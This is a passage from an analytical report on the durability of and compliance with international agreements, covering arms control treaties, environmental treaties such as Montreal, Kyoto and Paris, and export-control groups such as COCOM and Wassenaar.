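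Budlong warns against concluding that verification shortens a treaty's life, and the study's design supports that caution. The study codes an agreement as "long" if it lasted more than 24 years and "short" otherwise. An agreement from 2005 could not have been long by 2021, so the coding treats agreements still in force but too young to qualify as if they had ended early. Most of the cases that did not fit the pattern were young agreements. The study also counts replaced treaties as still in force, so START I would be counted as continuing through New START, although it lasted fifteen years.

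The comparison also mixes unlike agreements. The unverified group includes the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, both voluntary export-control bodies, while most of the verified agreements are between the United States and Russia. Governments insist on inspectors when they distrust each other and have a lot to lose, and those agreements are the most likely to end for other reasons. So the fact that verified agreements end more often doesn't show that verification is the cause.

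Nelson reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The dissertation scores each of the 35 agreements from 0 to 7, with one point for broad scope and one for each of six kinds of provision, including verification, data exchange and review conferences. Members were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored 4 or more. Nelson argues that narrow agreements are easier to reach but leave members uncertain about everything outside their terms, so a change in technology or politics soon makes them look like a bad deal.

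This evidence is thin too, since only three agreements scored above 5 and the scores come from one round of student coding. Nelson presents the CFE Treaty as durable because of its intrusive inspections and exchanges of information, but Russia had already suspended its participation in 2007 and has since left. Lippert scores the same treaty closer to failure than to success. The two studies do not establish how verification affects survival, but they do show that a base rate from unverified agreements should not be used directly to forecast the survival of a verified accord between rivals, or the reverse.

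The question is harder to answer because verified treaties mostly come from one short period. The 128 agreements in *AMC Data*, a project of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, include 17 new agreements with independent verification from the 1990s. Using the same database, Wan and colleagues found no such agreements from the 2000s and two from the 2010s, including New START. They think states accept inspection when they feel highly vulnerable to each other but also trust each other a little, as in the last years of the Cold War. If so, inspection and durability may both depend on political conditions at the time.

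Wan and colleagues also call the nearly 40% of agreements with no oversight fragile, since nothing in them would slow a collapse. They base this on the agreements' design and do not compare how long agreements with and without oversight lasted. The Hotline Agreement, which has no inspectors, has outlived every strategic treaty.

### Agreements that never take effect

All these rates are measured from the day an agreement enters into force, and many never do. In Kreps's data, 19 of the 48 proposed agreements (40%) had not taken effect. SALT II never entered into force, and neither has the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which needs ratification by 44 named states. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

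Even after a treaty enters into force, some states that signed it have not ratified it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap across the Uppsala database. The share of signatories that had not ratified was 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. The paper's closing note gives newer, lower figures of 22% for the nuclear ban (21 of 95 signatories) and 17% for the Arms Trade Treaty (25 of 143).

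They then asked whether a treaty's design explains the gap. They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether the treaty is bilateral or multilateral. Stricter verification was associated with a slightly smaller gap, which is weak evidence against the worry that inspections scare states off. They suggest that domestic politics is the cause, based on individual cases and earlier research, because the database does not measure domestic politics.

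A forecast that starts at signature can be much lower than one that starts at entry into force, because some signed accords never take effect. If a hypothetical 40% never did, a treaty with a 56% chance of lasting ten years once in force would have only a 34% chance, counted from signature, of taking effect and then lasting that long. Two governments can avoid much of this risk by having their accord take effect as soon as both sign, but the domestic commitment behind it would be weaker.

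### How often states break them

Nelson found violations in 12 of the 34 agreements with usable information, or 35%. The violations range from trivial to grave. Austria and Yugoslavia each broke the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military transparency by announcing a troop movement late. Russia broke the Open Skies Treaty by restricting some flights. Nelson also counts the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a breach of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration that covered much more than arms control. Agreements that combined weapons limits with transparency measures were violated least often, in one of seven cases, compared with three of eleven for agreements that covered only nuclear limits, but a difference of one or two cases would erase that gap.

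Andrew Reddie's dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, examines compliance directly. It uses its Arms Control Design Dataset, which records each agreement's type, membership, verification and any expiry clause, to test how these features relate to whether states complied. According to Budlong's summary, the risk of non-compliance was high both for agreements with no verification and for those with the strictest kind, in which one member can demand an inspection of another at short notice. Reddie found no significant difference between bilateral and multilateral agreements.

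The risk may be high under the strictest verification because inspectors find more of the cheating, or because states demand strict inspections only of partners they already expect to cheat. Neither explanation implies that inspectors cause cheating.

The table covers the major treaties and includes only violations that undermined a treaty's main purpose or its means of verification.

| Treaty | Members | Serious violators | Share of members | Who established the violation |
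|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | About 190 | 6 | 3% | Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| BWC | About 190 | 1 | 0.5% | Russia's president acknowledged it |
| CWC | 193 | 1 | 0.5% | Investigators from the treaty's own organisation |
| ABM Treaty | 2 | 1 | 50% | The Soviet government admitted it |
| INF Treaty | 2 | 1 | 50% | The United States, backed by NATO; Russia denied it |
| New START | 2 | 1 | 50% | Russia openly stopped inspections and data exchange |
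| SALT I Interim Agreement, START I, SORT | 2 each | 0 | 0% | Lesser disputes only |

The three bans have had eight violators among about 570 memberships, or 1.4%. But all three bans and three of the six strategic treaties have had a serious violation, for a total of six of the nine treaties, or 67%.

Between 1991 and 2011, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found six states in breach of the safeguards agreements required by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Iraq, Romania and Libya later returned to compliance. Romania reported its own past breach after the fall of its communist government.

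A poor compliance record makes further violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime more likely, according to Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*. Kaplow argues that a state gives up nuclear weapons partly because others do, and that its restraint is worthwhile only if others comply enough. It cannot observe their level of compliance, so it judges at first by the treaty's design and later by the treaty's record. If more cheating comes to light than it expected, it may conclude that compliance is too low and start to cheat as well. Tests on data about violations of the regime strongly support this.

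Forecasts need to account for the possibility that one violation can lead to others. A 1.4% share of violators describes treaties in which violations did not spread. By Kaplow's argument, years without a known violation also reassure members, but only if the treaty has some means of detecting cheating. Without inspections, a clean record gives members little evidence that others are complying.

**Biological weapons.** The BWC has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its three founding sponsors, broke it. After signing the ban in 1972, it expanded its biological weapons programme and employed tens of thousands of people in it, many under cover of a civilian drug and vaccine agency. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists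 who defected from 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. For about seventeen years, a compliance rate based on confirmed violations would have been 100%.

The BWC still has no standing verification system. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, this is partly because weapons work can look like ordinary biology and partly because disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls sank the negotiations. The BWC's 0.5% and the NPT's 3% are therefore not comparable, because the NPT has a large inspectorate and the BWC has none.

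**Chemical weapons.** Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The treaty had removed most of Syria's stockpile but failed to stop the use of what was left. The United States and Russia both missed the treaty's 2012 deadline for destroying their own stockpiles, but did so openly and under inspection, and finished in 2023 and 2017 respectively. Missing the deadline was technically a breach, but few people would consider it as serious as Syria's.

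In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile of prohibited range. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. The treaty continued for another five years, during which Russia deployed the missile, according to Washington. Members can thus treat an agreement as still in force while they argue over how to respond to violations, even ones they are sure of.

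Violations did not always end a treaty. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar, and the treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left for unrelated reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines this case along with those of Germany under the Versailles treaty, Iraq and North Korea. All three multilateral bans also remained in force after violators were exposed. Of the other two strategic treaties with serious violations, the INF Treaty ended because of the violation, and New START expired while the violation was still going on.

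### Who decides that a treaty has been broken

Much of the public record on violations comes from the US State Department, which reports to Congress each year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. These reports are detailed and draw on intelligence that outside researchers don't have, but they are also one party's judgement of its rivals. The CWC's own investigators have attributed attacks to only one member government, Syria's, while recent American reports list Syria, Russia, Iran and Myanmar as non-compliant. Counting all four raises the share of members in violation from 0.5% to 2%. The additional findings may well be right, but no international body has confirmed them.

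The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one of the department's compliance reports for accusing other countries on little published evidence. The article appeared as the Trump administration was itself leaving the Open Skies Treaty and signalling that it would not extend New START. It had already left the nonbinding Iran nuclear deal in 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it.

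American sources agree that Russia's compliance has worsened. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a catalogue of treaties for members of Congress, describes a sharp deterioration. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), which reviews American reports from 1984 onwards, finds that Moscow's violations follow the state of relations between the two countries: they were frequent in the tense 1980s, fell after the Cold War and rose again as rivalry returned. Moscow may cheat more when relations are bad, and Washington may also look harder and be readier to publish what it finds. The reports cannot be used to tell these explanations apart, because the American government both looks for violations and publishes the findings. Under either explanation, recorded violations rise when relations are at their worst, which is also when a treaty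 is most likely to end.

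## How durable are environmental treaties, and do states keep them?

The large environmental treaties have lasted better than the strategic arms treaties. Seventeen of the best known, all open to states worldwide, cover whaling, wetlands, trade in endangered species, dumping at sea, migratory species, the ozone layer (two treaties), hazardous waste, biodiversity, biosafety, the climate (three treaties), desertification, trade in dangerous chemicals, persistent pollutants and mercury. By December 2026 they had accumulated about 590 agreement-years, and none had ended. By the rule of three, the chance of one ending in a given year is probably below 0.5%, which implies that at least 95% would survive ten years.

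Like the figures for the arms bans, that estimate overstates durability because it covers famous survivors, and one of the seventeen, the Kyoto Protocol, is dormant. The protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, is still in force, but its last targets expired on 31 December 2020, the same day the amendment that created them took effect.

### How many there are, and how many have ended

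The fullest record of environmental treaties is the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB), which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell started at the University of Oregon. Its new host, Université Laval (2025), says it contains nearly 3,000 treaties, many of them bilateral. The number of multilateral agreements depends on the counting rule. IEADB's *IEA Database Version Release Notes* list 1,275 in January 2017, but the database counts each amendment as an agreement and keeps treaties that have ended or never took effect (IEADB, *Definitions*). Kim (2013), in *The emergent network structure of the multilateral environmental agreement system*, left out amendments and found 747 agreements concluded between 1857 and 2012. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, also treated protocols as changes to a parent treaty and worked with 371 agreements from 1945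 to 2015.

The database also includes nuclear test bans, nuclear-weapon-free zones and treaties on chemical and bacteriological weapons, so its full list overlaps with the arms control class.

Counting treaty terminations is harder than counting treaties. The QoG Institute's *International Environmental Agreements Database Project*, a version of the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB) arranged by country, has a yearly series for terminated agreements. But a terminated treaty with 40 members appears in 40 countries' totals, so adding the totals does not give the number of treaties that ended. A proper termination rate would have to come from the raw treaty files, which IEADB publishes and updates every week. The database also groups legally related agreements into "lineages", which makes replacements easier to spot. For example, the 1954 convention on oil pollution from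 ships shares a lineage with MARPOL, the broader convention that replaced it.

Most environmental treaties that end are probably replaced by new ones. A 1952 convention on fishing in the North Pacific was replaced in 1993, and the environmental agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States was replaced in 2020, when the three countries also replaced their trade pact. Adding these two and the oil convention to the seventeen gives three endings, all by replacement, in about 680 agreement-years. That is 0.4% a year, which implies ten-year survival of 96%. The twenty treaties were hand-picked rather than randomly sampled, and the small regional agreements that make up much of the database probably end at a higher rate.

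### Treaties that change and treaties that stand still

Some treaties last because their members keep adapting them. Laurens and colleagues found that members had formally adapted 141 of the 371 agreements (38%) at least once by 2015, through protocols or amendments. Members adapted agreements more often where many original signatories had failed to ratify, where many newcomers had joined, and where the treaty set up a regular conference of its members.

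The other 62% had never changed. Their members can still act through decisions that need no amendment, so these agreements are not necessarily dormant. IEADB's *Research notes* find that conservation treaties have shifted from amendments towards such decisions, and that treaties protecting particular species are more active than those protecting particular places. But some old agreements are clearly out of date. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* cites a 1950 convention on protecting birds, which its members have never amended.

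Adapting a treaty can also drive members out. Ten countries concluded the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946 to keep whale stocks large enough to hunt. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero. The convention survived, but its purpose had changed, and Japan eventually left.

### How often members leave

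Leaving an environmental treaty is legally easy. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, coded the exit clauses of 619 multilateral environmental agreements. About 34% require exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter require less and only about 2% require more. The remaining 36% set no notice period, and some of these may not allow withdrawal at all. Where a treaty sets a period, a state can almost always leave within a year of giving notice, although some treaties bar notice for the first few years.

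Governments do not seem to want leaving treaties to be easier. Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign agreements with long notice periods for withdrawal, perhaps because these also keep other members from leaving quickly. States were also more likely to sign when the exit clause resembled those they had accepted before.

Few states have used these clauses to leave the major treaties. The three climate treaties are the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Together they have had three completed exits in roughly 12,000 member-years, or about 0.025% a year. That is slightly below the rate of roughly 0.04% for multilateral treaties of all kinds. The pending American exit from the UNFCCC would raise the climate treaties' rate to about 0.033%.

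Famous exits are only a small part of the total. In *Withdrawal from IEAs*, a message to a mailing list of scholars, Morin (2019) named four well-known cases: Canada's exits from Kyoto and from the convention on desertification, the American exit from Paris, and Japan's from the whaling convention. He asked for others. All four exits took effect after 2010, but Schmidt counted withdrawals only up to that year and found that about one environmental treaty in twelve had already lost a member.

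| Exit | Notice | Took effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | Dec 2011 | Dec 2012 | Never returned |
| Canada, desertification convention | Mar 2013 | Mar 2014 | Rejoined in 2017 |
| Japan, whaling convention | Dec 2018 | Jun 2019 | Still out |
| United States, Paris Agreement | Nov 2019 | Nov 2020 | Rejoined in February 2021 |
| United States, Paris Agreement | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | Still out |
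| United States, UNFCCC | 2026 | Due in 2027 | Still a party |

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol took effect sixteen days before the end of the period in which it had to meet its emissions target. Its emissions were far above that target, and the environment minister said buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. By leaving in time, Canada avoided a finding of breach, so a dataset of violations will not include it. Kyoto's penalties may not be why Canada left, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are no more likely to leave international organizations that have tough enforcement.

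Japan had kept hunting whales under a clause of the whaling convention that allows killing them for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. After leaving the convention, Japan gave up Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

The US withdrawal from the UNFCCC could be harder to reverse than either of its withdrawals from the Paris Agreement. President Biden rejoined Paris with a letter that took effect after thirty days. But only UNFCCC parties can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the UNFCCC first. The Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new Senate vote. The Loop's *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility*, an article on a political science blog,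 suggests that the next administration could reverse the withdrawals. It adds that some bodies may do better without the United States. For example, the International Tropical Timber Organization could now tighten its sustainability certification without US complaints of trade discrimination.

According to a commentary in C3 News Magazine, the United States sent no official delegation to the 2025 climate conference in Brazil and did not report its emissions that year. Reporting is a binding duty under the UNFCCC, so the United States breached the treaty before leaving it.

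### The Montreal Protocol: near-complete compliance, with one serious breach

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. It sets each country a schedule of cuts, measured against its own past production and consumption. The first schedule required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Members soon tightened it to a complete phase-out by 1996, and by 2010 for developing countries.

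The Montreal Protocol was easier to tighten than most treaties. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out schedule, and the change binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Some of the companies that had lobbied against the protocol also developed profitable substitutes, and by the early 1990s they were pressing for stricter rules.

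China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it offered poorer countries no money or technology. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay poorer countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The fund has since received more than four billion dollars. It makes compliance cheaper for the countries it supports, and because it pays project by project, it gives outsiders a reason to check what factories are doing.

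The Montreal Protocol also bans imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, so producers outside the treaty risked losing their markets. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, but whether the ban caused states to join is disputed. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* cites studies that credit the ban and one that does not. It also finds that, among 647 environmental agreements, those with trade restrictions gained more amendments and more members. This is only a correlation, and negotiators may put trade restrictions into the treaties they care about most.

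When a country misses a target, the country itself, another member or the treaty's secretariat can refer the case to a committee of ten members. The committee works out a plan with dates, and the full membership approves it. Members offer help first, but they can also suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

The main early test of compliance with the Montreal Protocol came in 1995, when Russia and several of its neighbours warned that they would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The members accepted a later timetable and linked it to international funding and limits on Russian exports. Russia closed its CFC production at the end of 2000, almost five years late. This would count as a violation under a strict standard, but the procedure did lead to the phase-out the treaty required.

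**The missing CFC-11.** By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Scientists can check such reports against the air. Sunlight destroys the gas slowly, over an average lifetime of about fifty years, so

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount in the air / lifetime.

The atmosphere held about five million tonnes of the gas, and sunlight destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 35,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have added about 65,000. Old foam and refrigerators leak, so some emissions were expected, but those leaks should shrink over time.

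In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The pattern pointed to new production in eastern Asia. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam makers, and eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11.

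In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma record spikes in the gas when the wind blows from polluted regions. The researchers ran weather models backwards from those spikes and estimated that eastern China's annual emissions had grown by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for 40–60% of the global increase, and no station was well placed to locate the rest.

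The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The treaty's members asked for more information but did not use the non-compliance procedure against China, so a count of official findings misses the most serious known breach of the CFC ban. The breach was small compared with what the treaty had achieved, since the unexplained increase was about 4% of the late-1980s peak of roughly 350,000 tonnes a year.

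### Kyoto: everyone complied, depending on who counts

The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries individual emission targets for 2008–2012, mostly relative to 1990. A country could meet its target by cutting its own emissions, buying surplus allowances from a country below its target, or buying credits from projects that reduced emissions elsewhere.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen examined the Kyoto Protocol's final accounts in the journal *Climate Policy* in 2016. Of the 36 countries that took part for the whole period, 27 kept emissions within their targets. The other nine, among them Japan, Spain, Norway and Austria, emitted too much but used credits or allowances to cover the difference, so all 36 complied. The United States and Canada had also negotiated targets at Kyoto, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. Both emitted well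 above their targets.

| What one counts | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, after credits and trading | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Participants, own emissions only | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| With Canada and the United States, after credits and trading | 36 of 38 | 95% |
| With Canada and the United States, own emissions only | 27 of 38 | 71% |

The 95% is the share of states that met the target they had negotiated under the Kyoto Protocol. It is not strictly a compliance rate, because it counts the United States, which never joined. It also understates the effect of losing the United States and Canada, which together produced nearly 40% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide in 1990.

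The total also overstates the participants' effort. Together they beat their targets by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Shishlov and colleagues attribute about 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus that Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries held because their economies had collapsed after 1990, before anyone set a target. Generous rules for counting forests contributed another 0.4 billion. Without the hot air, the group would still have beaten its combined target by 0.2 billion tonnes, but without the forest rules as well, it would have missed by about 0.2 billion.

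Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2015 that about three-quarters of the credits issued under one Kyoto scheme, used mostly in Russia and Ukraine, may not have represented real cuts in emissions.

The protocol's main penalty was also weak. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. Japan, Russia and Canada declined to take targets for that period, so the penalty would have had little effect on them.

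### Paris: a duty to plan, but no duty to succeed

The Paris Agreement requires each member to submit a new climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, to take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and to report on progress. It does not require the member to reach the target in the plan. In the final hours of the 2015 conference, the American delegation objected to wording that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. The organisers changed "shall" to "should" and described the change as correcting an error. A binding target would probably have needed the US Senate's consent.

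In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that governments' plans under the Paris Agreement must reflect their highest possible ambition, and that governments must make serious efforts to carry them out. The agreement's compliance committee cannot impose penalties. If a member submits no plan, the committee can ask why, offer help and record the failure.

In the 2025 round, plans were due by 10 February. By then, 13 of 195 members (7%) had submitted one, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. One was the United States, whose plan the Biden administration submitted a few weeks before President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal. About 110 members (a little under 60%) had submitted plans when the annual climate conference opened in November. The February deadline comes from a conference decision that the treaty refers to, so lawyers could argue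 over whether missing it is a breach. A member that submits no new plan at all would find it harder to argue that it had complied.

Countries can comply with the Paris Agreement without being on course to meet their targets, because missing a target is not a violation. In its 2025 *Emissions Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if every country carried out its plans in full, and 2.8°C under the policies then in place. The difference of 0.3–0.5°C is a rough measure of how far those policies fell short of the plans. A forecaster will therefore find a much better record by measuring compliance with the agreement than by measuring whether states keep their promises, and neither measure shows how demanding the duties are.

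### Whaling: a third of the catch was missing

For decades, members of the whaling convention counted their own catches and sent the totals to its commission. In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an environmental adviser to President Yeltsin, disclosed that the Soviet Union had falsified its totals. Biologists who had sailed with the Soviet fleets had kept some of the real records, and other records turned up later.

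Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimated that the Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and left about a third of them (179,000) out of its reports. The falsification was worst for protected species. In the Southern Hemisphere, Soviet fleets reported killing about 2,700 humpbacks but killed more than 48,000. Cheating became harder after 1972, when members of the International Whaling Commission began placing observers on one another's ships.

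Since the ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, legal exceptions have mattered more than false reports. Members that object to a new rule in time are exempt from it. Norway objected and still hunts commercially. Iceland left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to do the same. Both complied with the convention while killing whales for sale, so compliance was high even though the ban was incomplete.

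### How much rests on self-reporting

| Treaty and duty | Official record | What a further check showed | Source of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal: end CFC-11 production | Almost none after 2010 | Emissions up by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012 | Air samples, undercover investigators |
| Kyoto: meet the 2008–2012 target | 36 of 36 | 27 of 36 without credits and trading | National inventories, reviewed by outside experts |
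| Paris: submit a plan by February 2025 | 13 of 195 | No difference | Public register |
| Whaling: report catches (Soviet Union) | About 355,000 whales | About 534,000 whales | Fleet records released after the Soviet collapse |

Compliance with environmental treaties ranges from 7% to 100%. The lowest figure is the most reliable because it measures whether governments filed a document, which anyone can check. The figures for CFC production, emissions and catches all began as governments' own reports. Of these three, Kyoto's emissions figures are the most reliable, because experts from other countries reviewed each inventory and carbon dioxide from fuel is fairly easy to calculate from energy statistics. However, the reviewers could not tell whether an emissions credit represented a real cut.

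False reports went uncorrected until someone had an independent way to measure the same thing. Atmospheric measurements revealed the new CFC-11 about six years after emissions began to rise. The false Soviet whaling figures stood for more than forty years because no source outside the fleets could contradict them.

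## Why have export-control groups survived, and how well are their rules followed?

Since 1950, supplier states have set up six main groups to coordinate their export controls. Only the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), the Cold War embargo group of the United States and its allies, has closed. The groups have lasted far better than the strategic arms treaties. Whether members follow the rules is much harder to establish, because governments keep most licensing decisions secret.

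### How a group controls a sale

Today's groups all work in much the same way. Members agree on a control list that describes goods by their technical specifications, such as the precision of a machine tool or the range of a missile. Each government writes the list into its own law, so a company needs a licence to export anything on it. When a company applies, its government decides alone, following the group's guidelines. Changes to the list or the guidelines need consensus, so any member can block them.

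If a member government refuses to let a firm sell a controlled pump to a buyer suspected of working on nuclear weapons, the buyer can try a firm in another member country. To prevent this, governments notify one another of the licences they deny. Under the "no-undercut" practice, a government that receives such a notice should consult the one that refused before it approves an essentially identical sale. In the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, a notice stays in effect for three years.

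The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), requires less of its members. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, but for the more sensitive items it has to tell the other members within sixty days.

| Group | Began | Members | What a member should do before a sale that another opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
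| COCOM | 1950 | 17 when it closed | Win the approval of every member |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Consult the member that refused |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 43 | Consult the member that refused |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Consult the member that refused |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Nothing, but report some sales afterwards |

The sixth group, the Zangger Committee, only interprets the NPT's export clause.

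### COCOM: strict rules that members could waive

COCOM began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says its founders probably never wrote their agreement down. No member had a legal duty to follow its decisions. The members worked in secret, and some might have had to leave if their voters had known more.

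The rules were still stricter than those of any later group. Members agreed not to sell embargoed goods to communist states unless all the others consented. A government that wanted to allow a sale asked for an exception, and representatives met every week in Paris to consider the requests.

COCOM members approved exceptions to their embargo worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. The number of exceptions rose from an average of about 885 a year in 1971–75 to 1,035 in 1978. The United States had a reputation as the strictest member but received about half of them, partly because its companies led the world in computers, which were among the most heavily embargoed goods. Every member had approved these sales, so they all complied with the rules. A compliance rate for COCOM would therefore have been a poor guide to how much technology was reaching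 the Soviet bloc.

At first, American aid kept countries in COCOM. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion. A US law, the Battle Act, provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states. The United States never cut off aid under the act, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. COCOM lasted another 39 years, so American pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The 1979 report found that European and Japanese officials still considered COCOM useful.

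**The Toshiba–Kongsberg case.** In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the control systems. COCOM's list barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine described the equipment to Japanese officials as a simpler model that it could legally export.

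Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of the trading company that helped arrange the deal, reported it to COCOM in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case became public only in 1987, after American officials pressed Japan and Norway. Japanese police arrested two executives, and the US Congress imposed sanctions on both companies. Norwegian police then found that machine-tool makers in other member countries had made similar sales.

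American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, but its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. The case is clearer evidence of weak detection. COCOM relied on each government to police its own companies, and a false description on a form was enough to get the sale past the check. The members learned of the sale from an insider about three years after the first machines were delivered.

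COCOM ended because its target disappeared. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members began helping Eastern European governments set up their own export controls in 1990. In 1992 they created a forum with their former adversaries to relax the restrictions in stages. In April 1993 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's purchases of high technology. The members closed COCOM on 31 March 1994 but agreed to keep their national controls until they had negotiated a successor.

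Whether COCOM's closure counts as a failure depends on the date chosen for its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Governments announced the arrangement on 19 December 1995, less than 21 months after COCOM closed, but did not adopt its founding rules until July 1996, more than 27 months after. If a successor must appear within two years, COCOM counts as replaced when the announcement date is used and as ended when the adoption date is used.

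### Wassenaar: Russia has a veto

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress, explains that COCOM was a closed group with named targets, while its successor, Wassenaar, has no named targets and is open to almost any state that meets its criteria. Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar. A COCOM member could block another member's sale, but a Wassenaar member can block only changes to the common rules and the admission of new members.

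Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement consider Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 a breach of the group's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. They cannot expel Russia, because decisions need consensus and Russia would have to agree. In 2024 American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, WorldECR (2024) reported, but Russia and Ukraine were both still among the 42 listed members at the end of 2025.

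Since 2022 Russia has vetoed several major additions to the control list. Brockmann and Héau write that it reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology, and that the Dutch trade minister expected it to block controls on equipment for making advanced computer chips. Russia has also kept out new members. Montenegro's government says the country meets every condition but Russia is obstructing its entry, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

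The Wassenaar Arrangement's less contentious work continues. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. Members also dropped controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. The next annual meeting, marking the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, was scheduled for December 2026.

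Members that wanted the blocked controls adopted them at home. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden all have national lists covering some emerging technologies, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The lists differ in wording and coverage, and the European Commission has warned that a company could avoid one country's controls by exporting through another.

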